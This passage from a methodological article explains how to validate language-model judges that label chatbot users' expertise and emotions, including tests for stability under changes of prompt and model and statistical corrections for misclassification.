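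### What ten examples from the same user teach the judge

The largest improvement in the table comes with the ten worked examples, each pairing one of the student's other queries with the student's own rating. With these examples and the query text, the error was 0.488, compared with 1.307 for the Copilot-style judge. The examples could help simply by showing how this student usually answers the rating question, so the lower error doesn't establish that they teach the model to read expertise from text.

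The students wrote about 32 queries each, so ten examples reveal nearly a third of a student's ratings. Those ratings probably vary by subject. A chemistry major might choose Intermediate for most chemistry questions and Novice for most accounting questions. A model given these examples can often label the next accounting question correctly by recognizing the subject and repeating the earlier rating, without judging how knowledgeable the question sounds.

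ExPerT's full prompt tells the model to estimate the student's usual level from the examples, treat that as the primary evidence, and normally move at most one level up or down for the current query. One self-described expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling computer processes. The text-only version labeled the request Novice because it was so broad. ExPerT labeled it Expert, citing fluent typing but also a similar query among the examples that was rated Expert.

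Predicting the student's most common rating for that subject among the ten examples could separate the two explanations. If this rule had an error near 0.49, the judge would be gaining little from the wording of the query. The published comparisons do not include it. Park and colleagues did train three conventional classifiers on the same kinds of input, using 70% of each student's queries for training, and their errors ranged from 0.865 to 1.026. So labeled data from the same students does not make every method accurate. But these classifiers were small neural networks trained on fewer than 900 queries, which makes them a weaker comparison than repeating a student's usual rating.

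When the examples came from other students, ExPerT's accuracy fell. Park and colleagues attribute this to differences in typing habits, which do vary a great deal between people. But other students' self-ratings also give no information about how the student being labeled rates themselves, which would produce the same drop.

The benefit of the typing data is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Adding it reduced the error from 0.488 to 0.398, but the text-only prompt also lacked the instruction to start from the student's usual level, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction. But a version of ExPerT that received raw keystroke timings instead of a summary for each word had an error of 0.483, so a longer prompt alone did not guarantee a better result. The summary seems to matter, but measuring how much would require a test that changed only the typing data.

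The 0.398 figure is an estimate for users who have already rated about ten of their own queries. For new users, the figures for examples from other users are a better guide. A product that can ask for ten ratings could instead ask people directly how well they know a subject. ExPerT is more useful where a person's level changes from one question to the next and repeated questions would be annoying.

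### ProfiLLM and simulated users

Collecting true labels from real people is slow, so some developers have language models play the users. David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, did this for a chatbot that helps people with computer and security problems. Their system keeps a profile of each user with 23 scores from 1 to 5, one for each topic, such as malware, storage or web browsers. Every score starts at 3. When the user sends a message, a judge decides which topics it concerns and scores the user's knowledge of each, and the system updates the profile by a weighted average:

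new score = α × score for this message + (1 − α) × old score

The weight α begins near 0.8 and shrinks as messages accumulate, so early messages change the profile more than later ones. One real user in the study reported "Access Denied" errors and said they had already checked the file permissions. The judge scored the message 2.75, which moved the user's score for file management from 3 to 2.8. The user's questionnaire score was 2.66.

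To create the simulated users, David and colleagues had 63 people complete a questionnaire that combined self-ratings with questions about practical experience. The answers formed three clusters, roughly novice, intermediate and advanced. The researchers generated 352 profiles by adding random noise to the cluster averages. GPT-4o turned each profile into a description of a person, then played that person in five troubleshooting conversations. Another model, Claude, rated how natural the conversations were and how well the user's behavior matched the profile. Removing the lower-rated ones left 1,315 conversations from 263 simulated users.

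Unlike the ExPerT comparison, this one includes a constant guess, because every score starts at 3. In a sample of 30 simulated users, that starting guess had a mean absolute error of 1.14. The error fell to 0.54 after one message on a topic and ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 over the next four. The researchers used this sample to choose among 36 combinations of model and settings, so these figures may slightly understate the error. Across the full set of users, the first message reduced the error by about 30% on average.

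The first message cut the error by 65% for novices and 55% for advanced users but raised it by 75% for intermediates, so the paper's headline claim of a reduction of up to 55–65% after one message holds only for some users. Intermediate users' scores are already close to the system's first guess of 3, so almost any change in response to a single message makes the estimate worse. Their error later settled at about 0.6. Results should be reported for each level because the average improvement hides the intermediate group, for whom keeping the first guess would have been more accurate.

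The later figures are also less comparable with the early ones than they look. The researchers calculated the error after the fifth message only for topics on which a user had sent at least five messages, and half of the message sequences had ended by the fourth message. A lower error late in the sequence could therefore come from better estimates or from an easier set of topics.

A more basic problem is that a simulated user writes the way a language model expects such a user to write. The prompt for users with low scores suggested craftspeople who work entirely by hand and people who prefer paper and face-to-face contact. Such characters are likely to make their ignorance obvious. Less stereotyped users are harder to label, such as an experienced administrator who types three words or a beginner who repeats an error message full of technical terms. The quality filter might have removed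 any simulated conversations like these, because the behavior would not seem to match the profile.

The chosen version of the judge also ran on GPT-4o, the model that wrote the users' messages. A model may recognize its own imitation of a novice more easily than a real novice. Cao and Huang's test has a milder form of this weakness, because its human participants played assigned levels of expertise.

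David and colleagues also tested the system on five real people, all graduate engineering students, who each had the same single problem to solve. As with the simulated users, the error fell sharply after the first message and then fluctuated. This is mildly reassuring for advanced users, but the group probably included no novices, so the test cannot show whether real novices resemble the simulated ones. Simulated users make it easier to find bugs and compare settings, but developers should report accuracy measured on real users with independently obtained labels.

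### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment and emotion judges need the same procedure, although human readers are a poor source of true labels for what a writer meant to express. When Li and colleagues compared labels from models and human readers with the authors' own, the models' F1 averaged 0.40 but ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 depending on the emotion. Every kind of reader did badly on realization, relief and neutral posts, while human readers who resembled the author matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. A developer who needs to detect one emotion therefore learns little from the average.

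The models in that study generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did. If the researchers had judged quality by agreement among labelers, the models would have looked considerably more trustworthy than was justified by how well they matched the authors' own labels. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

The largest published use of emotion judges on chatbot users was validated much less thoroughly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, applied 25 judges to more than 3 million conversations. Five of the judges detect broad themes in a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, low or high self-esteem, problematic use and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 detect specific cues, such as a user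 seeking emotional support or the assistant using a pet name. Each judge returns yes, no or unsure. To save computation, the system runs a specific judge only if a related broad judge has returned yes, and otherwise records a no. If a broad judge misses a theme, the system can therefore miss several cues at once, and testing each specific judge on its own would not reveal this.

Phang and colleagues checked each judge on a small internal set of conversations but give no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the judges sometimes misclassify conversations and present the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users. Their main evidence that the labels are meaningful comes from a survey. Among about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who answered it, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad judges and the judges for affection, seeking support and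 attributing human qualities to the chatbot.

The researchers also compared the judges' results with participants' self-reports in a 28-day experiment with 981 people. People who described themselves as lonelier at the start tended to trigger the judges more often. The evidence on emotional dependence and problematic use was mixed. People who reported more of either early in the study did not tend to trigger the judges more often, even though two of the broad judges are meant to detect these traits. But the heaviest users scored higher both on the judges and on the end-of-study questionnaires for dependence and problematic use.

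Correlations like these show that the labels carry some information about groups, but not how many of the labels are right. When a cue is rare, most of them can be wrong. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a cue, and that a judge catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the conversations without it. In 10,000 conversations it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five flags in six are false. Now suppose that the cue appears in 3% of conversations with people who call ChatGPT a friend and in 1% of everyone else's. The judge would flag 7.7% of the first group's conversations and 5.9% of the second's. Comparing the flags with the survey answers would show that the judge picks up a real difference between the groups, even though most of its flags are wrong.

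Cues were usually rare in this study. Most users triggered most of the judges in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The false-flag rate for those users must therefore have been low, because a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary conversations would have triggered far more often. But a false-flag rate of 0.5% would fit the data, and if the cue was truly present in 0.5% of conversations, about half of the flags would be false. Only a labeled sample with enough flagged conversations can establish what share of the flags are false.

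Long conversations create a further source of false positives. In the experiment, the system ran the specific judges on each message or exchange and marked the whole conversation as positive if any one of them triggered a judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and about 39% of those with 50, even if none contains the cue. (The analysis of ordinary ChatGPT users avoided this particular rule by giving the judge a whole conversation at once.)

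Phang and colleagues tested a correction. Instead of scoring a long conversation as simply positive or negative, they calculated the chance that a random selection of K messages from it would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, that chance is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flagged message out of 50 and a selection of five, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. This matters for any comparison between light and heavy users, because heavy users also tended to have longer conversations. After the correction, heavy users still triggered the judges more often, but the scores of the heaviest groups fell relative to the rest, so part of the original difference had come from the length of their conversations.

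## Testing whether labels survive changes of prompt and output format

An accuracy figure applies only to the prompt, model and output format used to produce it. Palta and colleagues ran a single prompt once over the Copilot conversations, so their results do not show how many of the roughly 16,000 conversations labeled Novice would have kept that label under slightly different wording. A developer can measure this without true labels by labeling the same texts again with a different prompt, model or output format. If the two sets of labels differ, some labels depend on choices that have nothing to do with the user, though matching labels can still be wrong.

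### How a change of wording flips a label

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two labels are plausible, with scores z₁ and z₂, and the temperature is T, the probability of the first label is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

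When a judge chooses between two labels, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores at a given temperature. Suppose it scores Novice 0.2 higher than Beginner for some user. At a temperature of 1, it answers Novice 55% of the time and Beginner 45%. If rewording the prompt moves the gap by 0.3 toward Beginner, Beginner leads by 0.1 and the probability of Novice falls to 47.5%. If Novice had led by 3, the same rewording would have lowered its probability from 95% to 94%, and the label would almost always have stayed the same.

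Temperature affects whether repeated runs reveal that two labels have similar scores. At temperature 0 the model always picks the label with the highest score, so this user is a Novice under the old wording and a Beginner under the new one nearly every time. Repeating either prompt would therefore make the label look stable. At temperature 1, two runs of the old prompt would agree only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.505), so the developer could at least see that the label is unstable.

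A rewording can shift the gap without changing the meaning because the model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, and two phrasings of one instruction become different lists. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and analyzes it with a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate how a function's output responds to a small change in its input. To a first approximation, the change in the gap is found by multiplying the change in each input number by the gap's sensitivity to that number, then adding up the results. The gap would stay the same only if those terms canceled out, and two phrasings having the same meaning doesn't guarantee that.

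A shift of 0.3 is not large compared with the variation that can occur when the same prompt is repeated. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o an identical prompt 100 times, asking it to choose between two business models, and found that the probability of one answer ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. This corresponds to a gap between the two answers' scores of about 0.75 to 2.4. The same answer scored higher every time, so a developer who looked only at the top-scoring label would have seen no variation.

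### Five tests and what to report

Each of the following tests changes one thing and keeps the texts the same.

| Test | What changes | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Fleiss' kappa; the share of texts whose label ever changes, with the number of runs |
| Paraphrases | The wording of the instructions | The average and lowest kappa between pairs of prompts; the share of users at each level under each prompt |
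| Label order and number of levels | The order of the list, or how finely it divides users | Weighted kappa; the share of users at each level; errors in each direction if true labels exist |
| Output format | The form of the answer | Kappa after converting the answers to a common scale; the share of unusable answers |
| Model | The model or its version | Kappa between models; each model's accuracy against true labels |

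For numerical scores, an intraclass correlation replaces kappa. The report should include the number of runs because the share of texts that change label at least once grows with more runs. If a text gets an unusual label in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing that happen at least once is 23% in five runs and 79% in 30.

Running these tests on the full dataset would be expensive, but a random sample of 300 conversations is enough to reveal serious instability. For a judge that returns a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three paraphrases of the prompt and ten runs of each. At 30 calls per text, the sample would take 9,000 calls and the full Copilot dataset about 750,000.

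### Repeated runs

Identical calls to a model can return different labels even at temperature 0. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, explain that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on how the hardware carries out the sums. This can change the label when two labels are almost equally likely. They cite studies in which 8–12% of classifications changed across 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt on the same texts.

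Cao and Huang ran this test on expertise labels. They had GPT-4o label the supposed sender of each of their exam questions five times. The table gives Fleiss' kappa across the five runs and the share of "Unknown" answers for the MMLU-Pro and ARC-MCAS question collections.

| Method | MMLU-Pro: kappa | MMLU-Pro: "Unknown" | ARC-MCAS: kappa | ARC-MCAS: "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.41 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 82.8% |
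| Reasoning first | 0.28 | 26.4% | 0.70 | 89.6% |
| Separate judgments of several aspects, combined | 0.40 | 14.8% | 0.47 | 25.6% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 0.85 | 32.0% | 0.75 | 86.8% |

With a direct prompt, the labels depended heavily on the run. On ARC-MCAS, kappa was 0.31. The corresponding raw agreement of roughly 80% overstates their consistency, because a judge that usually answers "Unknown" will often give the same label twice by chance.

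Majority voting raised kappa the most, but it does so for any judge that favors one label for a text, whether or not that preference reflects anything about the user. Suppose a judge answers Novice in 70% of runs on some text and Beginner in the other 30%. Two single runs agree 58% of the time. A majority vote of five runs gives Novice 84% of the time, and two such votes agree 73% of the time. The voting adds no information about the user. In this test there was none to find, because no user had asked these questions.

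Cao and Huang attribute the high kappa for reasoning on ARC-MCAS (0.70) to the frequent "Unknown" answers. That can only be part of the explanation, because the direct prompt also produced "Unknown" most of the time, but its kappa there was only 0.31. With reasoning, the model must also have picked out much the same few questions in each run as revealing a level. Perhaps those questions sounded harder or easier than the rest. Whatever the cue was, it came from the question, so these labels were stable but not valid.

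Exam questions without a user are an extreme case, and GPT-4o is an old model. Real messages often contain more evidence, which should widen the gap between the scores. But many chatbot users send only a single short question, and the experiment is a reason for caution when labeling them.

### Paraphrases

To test wording, the developer needs several prompts that differ in phrasing but not in content. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines how choices such as prompt wording can change research conclusions, describes a workable procedure. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite prompts until each task had at least five versions. They instructed o3 to preserve the task and the permitted labels exactly, and they reviewed the results by hand. The review matters because a rewrite that turns "little familiarity" into "no familiarity" changes the codebook.

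*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) applied a similar test to a judge that sorts work tasks by how exposed they are to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three rewordings of the prompt, and a small Gemini model used them to relabel 1,000 tasks. The new labels agreed with the originals on whether a task was exposed for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. On the full scale, 96–98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original label, but a one-level change can reverse the yes-or-no label if it crosses the cutoff.

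The three rewordings also agreed more closely with one another than with the original. For 99.8% of tasks, all three produced labels within one level of each other. One model had written all three, probably in a similar style, so comparing them only with each other would have made the judge look more stable than it was. Having several people write the rewordings better imitates what happens when another team builds the same judge.

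Other studies found much larger effects. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model, in the role of an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed, using five wordings with the same intended meaning and running each 20 times. Rearranging the clauses moved the probability of one answer by between 8 and 28 percentage points, depending on the wording used for comparison. Turning verbs into nouns moved it by 16.5 points from the original, and swapping in synonyms moved it by 3 points, which could have been chance. Asking a different question, which business model was better written, moved it by about 13 points, less than some of the rewordings did. All of these results concern one pair of texts, so they don't show what share of labels in a large dataset would flip.

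Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, used many more texts and wrote 20 equivalent prompts for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational. Liu ran them at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The easier task was sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a location or a person. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini was most accurate when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected, and least accurate when asked what kind of answer somebody asking the question would be expecting. On average across pairs of prompts, GPT-4o mini gave the same label to 71% of questions.

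The other task was to rate the truthfulness of 1,200 political statements on a six-level scale. Liu found that wording hardly mattered here and concluded that tasks based on factual knowledge are more stable than tasks based on interpretation. The data show only that the overall score was steady. GPT-4o mini's results ranged from 0.755 to 0.770, but Liu gave partial credit for near misses, counting a neighboring level as 80% correct. Two judges picking levels at random would agree at a rate of 0.61 under that scoring, which leaves little room for differences to appear. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of statements, so a large share of the individual labels changed with the prompt. Weighted kappa would have given credit for near misses and also corrected for chance.

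Liu also tried majority voting across prompts. With ten prompts in each vote, average agreement on the question-sorting task rose from 0.71 to 0.95 for GPT-4o mini, and accuracy rose too. Some of the rise in agreement may be automatic, because two random sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Voting across wordings is still more useful than voting across runs of one prompt, because it can cancel errors specific to one wording, though not errors that every wording produces.

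### Label order and number of levels

A model's labels can depend on which letter stands for each option, even when the wording of the prompt is fixed. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to flag harmful content, swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B went from too strict to too lenient. It wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable texts and missed 6% of bad ones before the swap, then wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46% after it. On another benchmark, the share of acceptable texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged fell from 97% to 33%. Qwen2.5 7B kept the direction of its errors on all three benchmarks. All three models are small and old, but the results show why a developer should report errors in each direction, since a single agreement figure would hide a reversal like Gemma's.

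In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked whether people also react to such changes. They gave the same altered instructions to five open models and to paid human labelers. Each model labeled each text 100 times per prompt. Ten people labeled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The table shows some results for rating how offensive a text is, given as Jensen–Shannon divergences. These measure how far the distribution of answers moved from the distribution under the original instructions, with 0 meaning no difference.

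| Change to the instructions | Llama 3.3 70B | Range of all five models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "or" to the list of labels | 0.03 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 |
| Asking for care | 0.04 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 |
| A typing error in a label | 0.09 | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 |
| Reversing the order of the labels | 0.18 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 |
| Asking for a confidence score | 0.40 | 0.19–0.43 | 0.33 |
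| Changing the number of levels | 0.53 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 |

The human figures are high throughout because each version went to a different group of only ten people, who would have differed somewhat even under identical instructions. But they vary little from row to row, whereas the models reacted strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others. In a separate statistical test, reversing the labels, changing the levels and asking for a confidence score did each change the human answers on this task, while typing errors and capitals did not.

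Changing the number of levels had the largest effect on most of the models. Some of this effect is unavoidable because answers on a six-level scale cannot exactly match answers on a four-level scale. A fairer test for expertise is to merge the labels from a five-level prompt into three groups and compare them with those from a three-level prompt. For the Copilot classifier, this comparison would connect the five-level results with the human check, which used three levels.

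Reversing the list of levels is the easiest of these tests to run on a model that judges expertise. If the model labels a user Beginner when the list starts with Novice but Intermediate when it starts with Expert, the text does not settle the user's level. The developer can record such users as uncertain instead of keeping the label from one order.

### Why studies of wording disagree

The largest recent experiment on prompt wording had much more reassuring results. Çelebi and Penczynski made about 703,000 calls to four models released in early 2026: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and a large and a small open model from the Qwen 3.5 family. The models labeled messages that players had written during economic experiments. One task was to recognize promises, and two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking about the other players' choices.

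The researchers varied the prompt's formatting, the sentence introducing the task and the role assigned to the model, and they reworded prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back. They tested each change on a minimal prompt, which had one-line descriptions of the categories, and on a full prompt, which contained the codebook written for human labelers. The codebook included detailed definitions, rules for difficult cases, and background on the experiment and the theory. They concluded that these changes had no significant effect on GPT 5.4 when it was given the full codebook. For the smaller and open models, changes helped on some tasks and hurt on others, with no consistent pattern.

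The published results can show how much of this robustness comes from the detail of the prompt and how much from the size of the model. For each model and kind of prompt, Çelebi and Penczynski made 12 comparisons of formatting and nine of framing (the introduction and role). The table gives the total number of comparisons in which the change had a significant effect on accuracy.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Full codebook |
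|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 7 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 6 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| All four | 30 of 84 | 6 of 84 |

Adding detail cut the share of significant effects from 36% to 7%. Model size made much less difference in these comparisons, and with the full codebook GPT 5.4 had four significant effects, more than any other model. Three of them came from a sentence naming the kind of game being played, which raised accuracy by about three points. That sentence arguably adds information, so it does more than change the wording. Rewording by translation changed accuracy by less than one point for every model when the prompt contained no worked examples. Size did matter when the codebook was padded with elaboration or irrelevant material, which had no significant effect on GPT 5.4 but did affect the smaller models.

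Prompt detail may also help explain the earlier studies' results. Liu's prompts named the answer types without defining them, and the business-model prompts did not define success. Pecher and colleagues, cited by Çelebi and Penczynski, found that prompts of around five words gave near-chance predictions and strong wording effects, while task descriptions of around 25 words gave much steadier results. But Liu's prompts were about as long as the longer ones, and accuracy still varied widely, so a short task description does not guarantee stable accuracy.

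Larger model size probably makes labels more stable when the prompt is short. Li, Papay and Klinger tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For prompt changes that shouldn't matter, such as synonyms and punctuation, the larger model's answers changed about half as much as the smaller model's on three of the four tasks and slightly less on the fourth. But the models belong to different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

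A third explanation is the choice of texts. Çelebi and Penczynski needed reliable true labels, so they kept only messages on which two human labelers had agreed. This left out the messages most likely to be borderline. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated 14 political science tasks with 13 models and three human labelers, and tested 64 versions of a standard prompt. Explicit classification rules improved agreement with humans the most, while techniques such as assigning the model a role contributed little. For most of the models, small changes of prompt altered labels significantly more often on texts that had divided the humans. A model's labels could therefore be stable on the messages kept from the economic experiments but change with the prompt on the harder ones that the researchers removed.

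The choice of statistic also matters. Çelebi and Penczynski compared prompts with McNemar's test, which looks only at texts that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. If b texts were right only under the first prompt and c only under the second, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value means one prompt was more accurate. The test is a sensible way to separate a real improvement from random variation, but it does not measure whether labels stay the same. Suppose two prompts label 200 users, and 30 labels are right only under the first and 28 only under the second. The statistic is 4 / 58, or about 0.07, so the test finds no difference, even though at least 58 users received different labels under the two prompts. The strict threshold, p < 0.001, also means the test can miss moderate differences in accuracy. On the smallest task, with 493 messages, if 60 messages were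 labelled correctly under only one of two prompts, accuracy would have to differ by about five percentage points to count as significant.

Çelebi and Penczynski give good evidence that rewording a detailed prompt rarely changes a capable model's accuracy on clear texts. They give less evidence about how many individual labels change, and very little about ambiguous users. They describe their setting as a best case because the players wrote within fixed rules and the categories came from formal theory.

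Expertise labels are usually less clearly defined than the labels in the economic experiments. The Copilot prompt describes each level in a paragraph but gives no worked examples and no rules for cases such as pasted text, and human readers struggled to tell its five levels apart. Its labels are therefore likely to be less stable than those in the experiments, even on a current model. A developer could reduce the problem by adding rules and examples for the boundaries between levels. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a task on which their human labelers had agreed poorly, and agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa with the same endpoints. Most of the recent models' labels also moved closer to the humans' labels.

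### Output format

This robustness may not extend to other output formats, because Çelebi and Penczynski required JSON, a standard format with named fields, in every call. Evidence from studies that did vary the format is less reassuring, although most of it covers very few texts.

Camuffo and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the statement that one business model was better than another, and asked for a yes or no, a rating on a five-point scale, or a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no in the yes-or-no format but leaned toward yes in the other two, while o4-mini was fairly consistent. They ran each format only 20 times on the same pair of texts, so the frequency of such reversals is unknown. Still, a score of 60 may not mean the same as a "yes", so developers should use true labels to choose the cutoff for converting scores into labels, and do so before looking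 at the final results.

Asking for several traits in one call saves money, but each answer then becomes part of the context for the next. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score a description of a new company on ten criteria, such as its team and finances, first in ten separate calls and then in one, repeating each condition 30 times. The scores differed significantly, at the 5% level, in 31 of the 40 comparisons. Most shifts were below ten points on a 100-point scale, but GPT-4o's score for the structure of the description moved by about 15.

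Changing the order of the ten criteria within a single call also shifted the scores, though less so for newer models. All 20 comparisons for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed a significant shift, of up to 12 points, compared with nine of 20 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, where the largest was about six points. With 30 runs on a single description, the test can detect small differences but can't show whether they would recur on other texts. Because adding a sentiment field to an expertise judge can change its expertise labels, the developer should compare the new labels with the old ones before combining the two sets.

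Reasoning has mixed effects. In Cao and Huang's experiment, asking GPT-4o to reason first lowered kappa on one collection and raised it on the other. Çelebi and Penczynski found that with the minimal prompt, reasoning changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by −11.5 to +19.7 points, depending on the task. With the full codebook, the change was at most 1.2 points and never significant, though reasoning still improved three smaller or open models by 6.5 to 9.4 points on recognizing promises. A capable model therefore benefits more from a longer codebook than from longer reasoning.

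Changing a model's reasoning effort can also shift its numerical scores. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two business plans 120 times at each of two settings, the average score rose from 54.6 at low effort to 65.0 at high effort, and the scores varied more. With a cutoff of 60, most users would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two averages. A developer who changes the reasoning setting therefore has to set the cutoff again.

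A language model writes from left to right, so it matters whether its reasoning comes before or after the label. If the reasoning comes first, the model uses it to compute the label's score, and different reasoning can produce a different label. An explanation that comes afterward cannot change the label and may simply justify it. But the request for an explanation is part of the prompt and can still shift the scores. In Li, Papay and Klinger's study, asking for a justification moved the models' offensiveness ratings more than most synonyms did. To isolate the effect of order, a developer can request the same two fields in both orders and compare the labels. Models that reason internally before answering make this distinction less clear, so the developer should keep their reasoning setting fixed during the test.

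The test should also directly compare a single word between tags, as in the Copilot prompt, with a label inside a larger JSON record. Some differences will come from the extraction script instead of the model, for example if the script cannot read "Novice/Beginner" or picks up a level that the model mentioned only to reject it. Unusable answers can distort the results if they are more common for some texts than others. Li, Papay and Klinger discarded any text for which a model had not produced 100 usable answers within 500 attempts. That was reasonable for their purpose, but if an expertise judge failed mostly on long or technical messages, discarding them would remove experts from the results unnoticed. The report should therefore give the share of unusable answers, broken down by message length and type.

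### Changing the model

Developers often have to change models because providers retire old ones. Çelebi and Penczynski compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 on identical messages. Neighboring generations reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 to 0.91 on recognizing promises and 0.84 to 0.88 on one of the strategic thinking tasks. The two human labelers reached only 0.48 on promises before resolving their disagreements, but this comparison makes the models look better because they labeled only messages on which the humans had agreed.

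Camuffo and colleagues found far less agreement among six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when each compared the same two business models 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85% of the time. This result is consistent with the high alpha values, because two language models can disagree completely about one difficult pair and still agree on most of a dataset. A borderline user's label could similarly change when a company switches providers.

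Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed more often on texts that had also divided human labelers. On the tasks where humans were more reliable, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 7.5% of the time when the three humans had been unanimous, and 25% of the time when the humans had been split. The pattern was almost the same on the tasks where humans were less reliable. The researchers suggest running several models on a sample and having people read the texts on which the models disagree, to look for gaps in the codebook. This finds unclear rules much faster than reading random texts, but it misses users whom every model mislabels in the same way, such as novices who paste in an expert's question, so people should still read some random texts.

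Before switching models, the developer should run the old and new models on the same set of texts with true labels. If the new model is more accurate, some labels have to change, so a lower kappa between the two models is no cause for concern. If accuracy is the same but many labels differ, the developer shouldn't treat a rise in the number of users labeled as experts after the switch as a change in the users themselves. The prompt may also need revision. The clearer codebook that helped most models in Nakamura and colleagues' study made Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B worse, so the detail in a prompt can stop helping when the prompt is moved to a smaller, cheaper model.

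## Drawing conclusions from labels that contain errors

Even an accurate and stable judge will mislabel some users, and these errors affect anything a researcher calculates from the labels. They can distort a comparison between groups far more than a researcher would expect from the judge's accuracy. With a few hundred true labels, the researcher can measure this distortion and correct for it.

### From the judge's count to the true share

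Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are experts, and that a language model correctly labels 70% of the experts and 90% of the other users. It labels 70 experts as experts, but also 90 of the 900 non-experts. The estimated share of experts is therefore 16%, when the true share is 10%, and fewer than half of the 160 users labeled as experts are experts.

Statisticians call the first rate the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and the second its specificity. If θ is the true share of experts, the judge reports

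p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language model judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, which recovers the true 10%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels non-experts as experts just as often as it does real experts. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In this example, estimating the specificity as 93% instead of 90% would give a corrected share of 14.3%, and estimating it as 84% would give zero. The margin of error therefore has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of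 AI reviewers* (2026) does this by redrawing both the data and the error rates at random 10,000 times, correcting the estimate each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The formula fails if the judge never uses a label, because it returns zero or a negative number when the reported share is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch where the judge had flagged none.

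### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose that the 1,000 users were native writers of English, and that the researcher wants to compare them with 1,000 non-native writers, of whom 10% are also experts. The judge is less likely to label these writers as experts. It identifies only 50% of the experts and mislabels 3% of the non-experts, so it labels 5% + 2.7% = 7.7% of the group as experts. The researcher therefore finds a gap of about 8 percentage points between two groups that have the same share of experts.

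The judge labels 88% of the native writers and 92% of the non-native writers correctly, so someone who checked only its accuracy would not notice that it underrates the non-native writers.

Correcting both groups with the same error rates makes things worse. Pooling the two groups to estimate the error rates gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 93.5%.

| | Native writers | Non-native writers | Gap in points |
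|---|---|---|---|
| True share of experts | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Share reported by the judge | 16% | 7.7% | 8 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 17.8% | 2.2% | 16 |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10% | 10% | 0 |

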